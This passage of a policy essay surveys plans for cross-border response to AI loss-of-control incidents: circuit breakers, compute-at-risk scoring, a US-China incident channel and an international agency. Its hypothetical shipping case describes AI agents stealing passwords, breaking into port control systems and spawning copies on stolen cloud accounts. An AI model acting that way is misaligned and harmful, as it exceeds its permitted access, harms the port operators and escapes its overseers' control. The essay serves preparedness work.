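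These terms would suit AI well. An expert trying to restore a foreign hospital's records might delete some of them, and would hesitate to start if that could lead to a lawsuit. But the treaty only obliges countries to answer a request, so every party could promptly refuse without breaking it.

Wilkinson and colleagues propose rapid-response teams for AI, based in the network of national institutes and starting with allies that already share intelligence. That is probably the fastest way to set them up, but it would leave out many of the countries most likely to need help. Wilkinson and colleagues' proposal for regional crisis hubs and shared forensic facilities would do more for those countries. The teams would also need models that can examine malicious code, so they should arrange exemptions from commercial safety filters before an emergency.

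### Telling the public

The first public message should tell people what to do, and it can go out before anyone knows the cause, as Hugging Face's did. Explaining the cause takes longer and can divide governments. The US and Britain formally blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017, seven months after the attack.

Disputes about the cause of a crisis can also damage the response. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, contested origins, politicised expertise and low public trust kept countries from reaching a shared view of the threat in the Covid-19 pandemic. The paper recommends joint attribution, in which several governments publish the same finding about who or what caused a crisis. A joint finding would be more credible than one government's claim, particularly if the group included a country with no stake in the answer. But governments shouldn't delay a warning about stolen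 passwords because they disagree about the cause.

### Finding the cause and publishing it

Airlines and aircraft makers compete, yet countries investigate crashes under shared rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. According to US regulations on FindLaw, the country where a crash happens is responsible for the investigation. The US can take part if, for example, an American company operated or built the aircraft.

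Representatives of other countries must hand over all the relevant information they have, according to the AAIB, Britain's air accident investigator. They may not reveal findings without the lead country's consent, but they can comment on the draft report and ask to have their comments attached to the final version. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, gives the deadlines in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. A preliminary report is normally due within 30 days, though it can stay confidential. The final report should be public within 12 months if possible. Otherwise, the lead country must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the crash.

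Countries often miss these deadlines. IATA's *Closing the Investigation Gap* (2026), a paper by the airlines' trade association, found published final reports for 68% of accidents in Asia and the Pacific between 2019 and 2023. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* says ICAO doesn't normally join an investigation unless the responsible country asks, so ICAO can't finish an investigation that a government abandons.

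The crash of China Eastern flight 5735 in March 2022, which killed all 132 people on board, shows how long a government can withhold an explanation. Tuoi Tre News' *Four years after deadly China Eastern plane crash, investigators offer no answers* (2026) reported that investigators had still given none by the fourth anniversary. China has cited national security for withholding a final report, according to Bloomberg's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Deliberate Fuel Cutoff* (2026). Data released by American investigators in May 2026 indicated that someone had deliberately cut off fuel to the engines, and the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Data suggest struggle in cockpit before deadly China Eastern plane crash* (2026) reported signs of a struggle in the cockpit. The public learned this only because the United States, where the aircraft was built, also had data.

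AI investigators should deliberately copy that feature by giving evidence to at least two countries from the start. They would also need a rule for which country leads, because an agent can run in one country and do damage in three others. The country with the worst damage could lead, and the home countries of the developer and the cloud company could have a duty to supply evidence. The developer's engineers would help but wouldn't set the scope of the investigation, whereas OpenAI set the scope for METR.

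### Rehearsing

A list of emergency contacts goes out of date when somebody on it changes jobs. The IAEA therefore holds exercises to test the nuclear arrangements, and the EU simulates large cyberattacks. EU-CyCLONe began during one such exercise in 2020.

The US guidance of October 2026 asks companies to hold their own drills. These could show whether engineers know how to stop an agent, but not whether a foreign official can reach those engineers or whether two governments would classify the same event the same way. A useful joint exercise would start without warning on a weekend, withhold the developer's name and include at least one country without an AI institute. The organisers should also publish what went wrong, at least in outline, so other countries can check for the same faults.

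### Five plans compared

The main published proposals disagree about which failures count as emergencies and who should act first. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examine cases where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results. They found no shared framework for spotting these cases and no clear threshold for an emergency response. They want governments and developers to agree on a definition and detection criteria, and developers to write and practise escalation protocols. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

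*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers a narrower set of cases, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The Hugging Face breach probably would not qualify. The plan treats accidental and adversarial loss of control differently. In an accident, such as trading agents draining a market by reacting to one another, automatic circuit breakers would separate the systems until people could check them. Against an AI that was actively undermining human control, officials would take increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

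He sorts these measures into three classes. Class 0 affects at most one data centre, Class 1 restricts networks or groups of data centres, and Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as power. He would reserve Class 2 for cases where humans are about to lose control of events, because the shutdown itself could harm billions of people.

This plan requires responders to know what kind of failure they are facing, but they may not know for days, and Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework. A sensible default would be to cut the connection quickly and reversibly, as for an accident, but restore it only after the checks he recommends for an adversary.

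Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, focus on the period before an emergency. Chinese law divides emergency work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI and set four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues want China to require developers to say in advance which dangerous capabilities will trigger which safeguards. They point out that the EU Code and the laws of California and New York already take a similar approach. Such a requirement would give officials in different countries comparable documents to consult in a crisis, but it wouldn't oblige them to respond when officials elsewhere contact them.

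Wilkinson and colleagues are more pessimistic about agreement in calm times. They expect rapid progress only when a crisis makes inaction too harmful, so they would draft treaties now and keep them ready. Their example is an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The amendment, which limits a group of industrial gases, existed in draft for years before countries adopted it in 2016. They also want governments to give AI institutes formal powers and funding for emergencies.

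A draft agreement prepared in advance would save time after a crisis, but it would give nobody any power during the crisis unless countries had already signed it. The history recounted in the paper also suggests that crises lead to lasting rules most often when they harm all major powers alike. If an AI agent from one country's laboratory damaged another country's port, the two countries would be more likely to argue about blame than to agree on lasting rules.

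*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows from the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes a two-layer scheme that covers only the AI systems developers use internally. In the first layer, developers and outside researchers send warnings to a government clearinghouse, which passes them to standing groups of specialists who already have a plan prepared. Each group specializes in hacking, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, or theft and sabotage of models.

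The second layer adjusts the precautions to the risk. One of its measures, effective compute-at-risk, is the product of three numbers:

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach both run from 0 to 1. Suppose a research model has 100 units of compute, an autonomy of 0.9 and, because it is in a sandbox, a reach of 0.01. Its score is 0.9, but if it gets out and its reach rises to 0.5, the score jumps to 45, fifty times as high. OpenAI's research model of July 2026 could have gone from looking almost harmless to looking very dangerous in this way. Mehta anticipates the problem and sets a minimum reach for any highly capable model, even a sandboxed one. A sandboxed model's score would depend heavily on that minimum, and he has not yet calibrated the scheme.

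Mehta's first layer would be the most useful place to start, because it gives each warning to people who already have a job to do. But he proposes it as a voluntary pilot. He would put two US agencies in charge, the Bureau of Industry and Security and NIST's AI testing centre (then called CAISI), but notes that neither can require incident reports or enforce a response, and the White House's demands in October did not change the law.

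### The first 72 hours

Suppose a Canadian shipping company uses AI agents to move cargo through busy ports. The agents use an American developer's model and run on cloud servers in Germany and Brazil. Early one Saturday in December 2026, several of them are delayed by a customs queue. They steal passwords, enter the control systems of ports in South Korea and Tanzania to move their own containers forward, and start more agents on stolen cloud accounts.

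| Hours | What happens | What nobody has the authority to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Cranes stop in Busan. Korea's emergency team traces the intruder to Germany and phones its German counterpart. Some Korean officers suspect North Korea | Nothing is missing yet, because the technical teams can reach each other |
| 6–12 | The cloud company identifies its customer, the Canadian firm, whose office is closed for the weekend | Order the servers in Germany and Brazil to stop together |
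| 12–24 | The developer recognises its model and sees that agents are in Tanzania too. Its lawyers want more facts | Make the developer warn Tanzania |
| 24–36 | Korea asks for proof that no government directed the agents. The developer offers a two-page summary | Inspect the developer's logs on behalf of all the countries involved |
| 36–48 | The Canadian firm switches off its agents, but the extra ones keep running. The developer could cut off the model for everyone, including 300 hospitals | Decide for all the affected countries whether to do so |
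| 48–60 | Tanzania asks for specialists. Two countries say they will reply after the weekend | Require a prompt answer, or protect the helpers from lawsuits |
| 60–72 | The last agents stop. Four governments give four explanations, and the developer wants to restart | Appoint a lead investigator, or forbid a restart everywhere until someone has found the fault |

Individual governments could do more than the last column suggests. German police could probably get a court order for the servers in Germany. The US government could pressure the developer, and in June it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models. Companies might also cooperate without an order. But no single government has power over the whole incident, and nobody is responsible for coordinating their responses.

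Several of the gaps would be fairly easy to close. Warning a victim, answering a request for help, protecting the helpers and choosing a lead investigator all have precedents in nuclear safety or aviation, and none requires a country to let foreigners run its computers. Agreeing on who may stop servers in two countries or cut off a model worldwide would be much harder. Governments could make progress on the easier steps before settling those two questions.

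### Models that nobody can recall

The developer in this example could cut off its model because customers used it through the developer's own computers. It could not do that if it had published the weights. Suppose 10,000 people had downloaded them and 99% agreed to delete their copies. A hundred copies would remain, and one might be enough to continue the attack.

Websites could still remove the download page, and cloud companies could refuse to run files with the same digital fingerprint as the model's. This would slow new users down, but a determined user could avoid the block by changing a single number in the weights, which would change the fingerprint. Somani and colleagues add that outsiders can modify open models with little oversight, which makes dangerous uses harder to detect.

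The response would therefore have to concentrate on protecting possible targets. Emergency teams would share information about the agent's methods, and software makers would fix the flaws it exploited. Countries that were slow to install the fixes would suffer longest, as they did with WannaCry. Testing before release is more valuable for an open model, since the developer can't correct a mistake by withdrawing the model.

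Open models can also help responders. Hugging Face investigated its attackers with a Chinese open model because commercial models refused its requests. A team in a country without a model access agreement could do the same without any company's permission. A ban on open models would take that option away and would not remove the copies already in circulation.

### When stopping does harm

Officials who think only about the agent may overlook what else depends on the same model. If cutting off the model would disrupt treatment in 300 hospitals, they have to compare that harm with the damage the agent might do if they wait. Suppose, for illustration, that the cut-off would cost 50 million euros in delayed care, while waiting another day carries a 10% chance of 300 million euros in damage. The expected cost of waiting is 30 million, so they should wait. If the hospitals had practised working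 without the model and a cut-off would cost only 20 million, officials should go ahead.

Gruetzemacher likewise argues that spare power supplies, food reserves and stocks of medicine reduce the harm from a larger shutdown, so leaders are more likely to order one when they need to. He considers such preparations politically easier than slowing down AI development. They would also help in a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, which makes them easier to justify to taxpayers who doubt that an AI emergency will ever happen.

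Developers could reduce the conflict by building switches that turn off only part of a system. In the shipping case, the developer might block the model from entering outside networks but let hospitals keep using it to summarise notes. The hospitals would have to know beforehand which functions could be turned off. A partial switch would be a poor choice if nobody understood how the agent was getting out.

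### When officials are too slow

The response in the first 12 hours of the shipping case would be fast for several governments, but the agents could enter many more ports in that time, and no telephone network can solve this. Gruetzemacher proposes making some decisions in advance and letting machines carry them out, as stock exchanges do when they halt trading after a sharp fall in prices and nuclear reactors do when they shut down automatically. He would design AI circuit breakers so that the system disconnects if the breaker itself fails.

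False alarms limit how drastic an automatic shutdown can be. If 1,000 data centres each had a breaker that tripped by mistake once in ten years, there would be about 100 mistaken shutdowns a year, or roughly two a week. That might be tolerable if each one paused a few agents for ten minutes, but not if it cut power to a city. So Gruetzemacher thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for the most drastic shutdowns, though he would allow exceptions with extreme thresholds.

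Besides being well engineered, breakers that work across borders would need neighbouring countries to agree beforehand on what trips them, who is told within minutes and who can switch the connection back on. Otherwise, if Germany's systems automatically cut their links to a foreign cloud, a hospital in Austria could lose access to its records without warning, and the Austrian government might suspect an attack.

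## How far have governments got, and what stands in the way?

If German systems cut a link without warning, Austria could rule out an attack by phoning Berlin, because officials in the two countries already work together. An American official who needed to reassure Beijing would find it much harder to reach someone and be believed. In September 2026 the US and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, probably the most concrete step governments have taken towards a joint response. By early December neither country had said publicly that the channel was working.

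### Three years to an agreement

According to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), President Xi Jinping appeared convinced in 2023 that the two countries needed an emergency line for AI. Their officials met in Switzerland the next year to discuss AI risks. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, thinks Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Soon after the talks, Ruhl's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024) argued for an emergency line anyway.

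In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend that each delegation to new talks include both senior officials and technical experts. They would keep export controls, open models and access to American models off the agenda.

The Trump administration showed little interest in such talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Lonergan (2026) recounts in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that American officials proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

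### What the two governments have announced

The September summit produced two agreements on AI. One was to hold a dialogue about its risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The other was to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry described both agreements in similar terms but used "AI" rather than "SI".

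In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent called the channel a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to "serious" AI incidents, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). The word "serious" isn't in the September announcements, so his speech is the best public hint that the channel is for warnings rather than routine exchanges. He also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release.

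Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Their governments' accounts of the AI discussion have little in common:

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A dialogue and an incident channel | A dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November | Trump: both leaders want at least "minimum guardrails". Bessent: humans must be involved in major military decisions | Xi: the countries should communicate more about AI safety risks and keep AI under human control |
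| The incident channel, in the reports from Shenzhen | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Trump told NBC that he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" would mean, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he spoke against strong regulation of AI. Bessent's account of a military agreement comes from a television interview on 20 November, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't include such an agreement, though its general statement about human control is compatible with one. It reports that the two sides will draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, which could eventually cover the channel.

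Officials could be working out the details of the channel in private, so the lack of public news doesn't mean it has failed. But Shenzhen was the obvious occasion to announce an opening date. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the Miami summit of the G20, a group of large economies. Reuters expects tariff cuts and the fate of a trade truce to come up there, but neither government has publicly promised a result on AI.

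### What is still not public

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has said what counts as an incident, who will staff each end of the channel, what must happen after an alert or when the channel will open. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether "incident" would mean a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash. Each would need different experts and perhaps a different phone number.

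The specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differ on what would trigger a call between the two governments. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American laboratory's agent entered China's electricity grid and left without damaging it, Triolo's trigger would require a call but Chan's would not. Triolo's is better in such cases because Beijing could mistake even a harmless intrusion for an attack. It would need a minimum level of seriousness, though, or the governments would have to contact each other every time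 an agent got past a login page.

Triolo also thinks each end would need dedicated technical staff. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly. Both suggestions can be followed if engineers answer every call and have a short list of cases in which they must alert a minister immediately.

Lonergan notes that the agreement has no means of enforcement or verification, so she classes it as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and so make accidental conflict less likely. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, also rejects the arms-control model and prefers one from public health. On either view, the channel could work without inspectors, but it would still need a rule about how the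 person who answers must reply. A reply such as "We have your message, and we are checking whether the agent is ours" would be useful within an hour, even if the full answer took a week.

China has not publicly set out clear objectives for the dialogue, which leaves the US to shape many of the proposed topics, according to a commentary from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The most detailed agenda may therefore end up being American, and Chinese officials who once suspected a trap may be slow to trust a procedure they had little part in writing.

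### Would anyone answer?

The US and Chinese armed forces already have crisis lines, but their record is poor. China suspended one hotline in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023, while it was still suspended, the US shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, and China declined the American defence secretary's request for a call with his Chinese counterpart. In November 2023 the two sides agreed to restore the hotline, but they have made little use of it since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which cites the South China Morning Post.

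China closed the line out of anger and refused the call as a protest, not because of any technical fault. An AI channel could fail for the same kind of reason. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times (2026). If an AI agent had escaped that week, Chinese officials might have been tempted not to answer a US call about it.

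There are some reasons to expect more cooperation. The American and Chinese defence departments are preparing a memorandum on crisis communication, and their working group first met on 2 and 3 November. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren argue from earlier mechanisms that the two countries can keep talks going when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which officers discuss dangerous encounters at sea. They would start the AI version with shared definitions of risks and incidents and a routine exchange of information, so that the people involved know one another before a crisis.

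That is good advice, but the maritime talks are a weaker precedent than they look. China cancelled them too in August 2022, and they didn't resume until April 2024. Regular meetings can make a channel more useful, but they may not protect it from an unrelated dispute. Giving the job to technical staff outside the armed forces might help, because a government could then cancel a meeting of generals in protest and still let its engineers exchange network addresses.

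A separate group of experts, convened by Brookings and Tsinghua University, wants a hotline for military AI as well. According to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*, the group fears that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network and leave each side only minutes to decide whether it was under attack. One automated defence could also trigger another before any official understood what was happening. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a hotline on which each side could say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. He also wants a common definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise both countries could claim to have it while giving their machines very different amounts of freedom. Neither government has adopted these ideas. Even if calls were answered promptly, a hotline might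 be too slow when each side has only minutes to decide, so limits on what the systems may do on their own matter more in such a crisis.

### Why a government might not call

Suppose an American developer's AI agent enters the network of a water company in Shanghai, looks around and leaves. The US government has to decide whether to tell China. Telling China would reveal a weakness, because American water companies may use the same faulty software. It would also show what the model can do, perhaps months before its release. The Shanghai company could use the admission to sue the developer. Officials in Beijing might also think the intrusion was a failed attack and the accident an excuse. If the US government says nothing, there's a fair chance that nobody in China will notice the intrusion.

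All four drawbacks fall on the country that makes the call, while most of the benefit goes to the country that receives it. Careful rules could reduce some of them. A first notice can leave out the software flaw, and the two governments could agree that a notice is not an admission of liability. The fear of being taken for an attacker is partly a reason to call, since China would be more alarmed if the US kept quiet and China then found the agent. The capability is harder to hide, because the fact that an agent got in already reveals something about what it can do. Governments are guarded about their models even with allies. In September, for example, Washington asked developers to withhold their models from Britain's AISI.

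A costly warning can be worth sending if the other country reciprocates and the channel lasts. Suppose two countries each spend $20 million a year on warnings that save the other $100 million. Each then gains $80 million a year. A country that stays silent saves $20 million this year, but if the other finds out and stops sending warnings, it loses $80 million for each year the channel would have survived. It would then come out ahead only if the channel would have closed within about three months anyway.

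The result changes if one country has most of the incidents. If its warnings cost it 80 million a year, it gains only 20 million, and the channel would have to last about four more years before honest reporting left it better off. These figures are invented, and they assume that the other side eventually discovers any withheld warnings, which it may not. But the US has most of the leading developers, so it would probably send more warnings than it received at first. Few people would expect four years to pass without a quarrel over Taiwan or chips.

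*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* describes an American worry that China will demand concessions for joining a channel, as it has with earlier ones. The paper argues that the best protection is for both governments to feel roughly equally threatened. It cites some movement in this direction, with Washington alarmed by Mythos and Beijing giving more priority to AI emergencies. That could change quickly if one side came to believe that only the other's models were dangerous. Bessent has already spoken of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

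### Governments can't report what they don't know

No federal law requires American developers to report AI incidents, so a US official willing to share reports with China may have none to share. In the Shanghai case, the US government might first hear of the incident through a complaint from China. Triolo thinks both countries need mandatory domestic reporting before they can agree on a threshold for notifying each other. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* attributes the absence of such systems to mistrust and a lack of dialogue. Mistrust explains why the two countries don't share reports, but it doesn't explain as well why neither collects enough reports from its own companies, which each could do without the other's help.

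China has more power over its companies but has trouble using it. In an article in Delo, Lee and Hedlin describe responsibilities divided among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the main economic planning agency and others, with no central body for AI safety. Some of these agencies lack technical skill, and many of the best experts work at private research institutes, which can't require a company to open its logs or change a model. An official could therefore order a developer to explain an incident but struggle to judge the explanation.

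China's internet regulator has recently called for developers to monitor their models' behaviour and guard against loss of control. It and the planning agency have also sent people into Chinese laboratories to discuss whether to limit the release of the most capable models. Lee and Hedlin want China to go further and copy the American task force's broad review of who should do what. The Chinese developer Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, are preparing a scheme that would sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers could publish green models in full and release yellow ones in stages to vetted researchers, but they would have to hold back red ones until a review was complete. Developers can't recall an open model, so this review could matter more than any hotline for China's many open developers.

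### Efforts that include other countries

A channel between two governments does not directly help other countries, such as Tanzania or Switzerland. Several wider efforts were under way by late 2026, but none had yet created a duty to warn anyone.

The UN Security Council, which met on AI in September, is the one body that could in theory order every country to report serious AI incidents, because its decisions can bind all UN members. But the US, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution, and most of the companies such an order would affect are based in the US and China. The Council is therefore unlikely to make rules, though it is a good place for smaller countries to raise questions in public.

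Finland, Norway and more than twenty other states have proposed an international agency and common protocols for AI incidents. The protocols could come first, because an agency would need much more from the participating countries, including money, staff and a treaty. If those countries agreed on what a first notice contains and which office receives it, they could start using the protocols among themselves without waiting for the United States or China.

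Britain plans to make AI standards the focus of its G20 presidency in 2027. Unlike the network of national AI institutes, the G20 includes both the US and China, so a definition of "serious incident" agreed there would cover nearly all the leading developers. But the group works by consensus and has no permanent staff, and each year's host chooses new priorities. The next host could drop a British standard unless another organisation, perhaps a technical standards body, took it over by the end of 2027.

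In October a group of scientists published an open letter asking for containment standards and an incident registry. A containment standard would tell laboratories how strongly to isolate an agent during a test, and could have prevented some of the year's incidents. A registry would let a laboratory in one country learn from an escape in another, but it would be too slow to help during the escape itself. Unless somebody had a duty to contribute, it would also miss incidents, as voluntary databases often do.

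A proposed rapid response network would come closer to an emergency service, with national AI institutes notifying one another of serious incidents within 24 to 48 hours. Whether that is fast enough depends mostly on when the notification period begins. OpenAI found the Medicare breach on 11 August and told Australia on 10 September. If it had told the American institute at once and the institute had used the full 48 hours, Australia would have known by 13 August, four weeks earlier. But the network would have saved almost no time if the period had begun only when OpenAI finished checking the facts.

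The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two days, so a notice could have arrived after the agents had finished. It might still have helped identify whose agents they were. Hugging Face did not know this when it announced the attack on 16 July, and the institutes could have asked the developers in their countries that day to search their logs.

### A hotline, a network or an agency

The three main options are good at different things:

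| | US–China hotline | Network of AI institutes | International agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in an emergency | Minutes, if someone answers | 24 to 48 hours, as proposed | Hours, once it has a duty officer |
| Time to set up | Months | Months, since the network exists | Years |
| Membership | Two states | Ten members, without China | Potentially every state |
| Power | None over the other side | None over companies or members | Whatever its treaty grants |
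| Most likely way to fail | A quarrel closes it | It has nothing to pass on | The US or China stays out |

The agency is the most ambitious of these proposals and the easiest to attack. The first objection is that it would come too late. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA began work in July 1957. If an AI agency took as long to set up, and OpenAI kept releasing a major model every three months, as it did in late 2026, OpenAI would release about fourteen before the agency began work. Supporters can answer that the long setup time is a reason to start now. After Chernobyl, countries agreed on a notification treaty within five months, partly because the IAEA already existed and had staff who knew the subject.

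Leaks are a more serious worry. An agency that received every country's reports would hold a list of unfixed software flaws and working attacks, and spies would try hard to get it. The supporters' best reply is that the agency needn't hold the dangerous material. A short first notice can leave it out, and the logs could stay with the company or the national authority. This would protect the secrets but make the agency more dependent on the goodwill of those who held them.

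An agency could also become a political weapon, and the large powers would compete to choose its director. But the alternatives are already political. The hotline depends on how well two presidents get along, and the American government has also told its AI institute to protect American companies from foreign rules. Permanent staff with fixed terms would at least have less to gain from any one company's success.

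The last objection is that adding another recipient for incident reports would duplicate existing channels. Computer emergency teams already exchange warnings about hacks, the AI institutes compare tests and the EU AI Office receives reports. An engineer could have to complete an extra form while an agent is still out of control. But the existing channels leave gaps, particularly for failures that don't involve hacking.

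These objections are persuasive against a large international regulator, but much less so against a small office with a duty officer, a standard form and an up-to-date contact list. An existing organisation could host the office. It could open without the US and China, although it would then have no direct authority over most of the leading developers. Twenty countries that pooled their victims' reports could still notice that one model was causing faults that looked unrelated, and a developer would find it harder to ignore a question from all twenty than from one.
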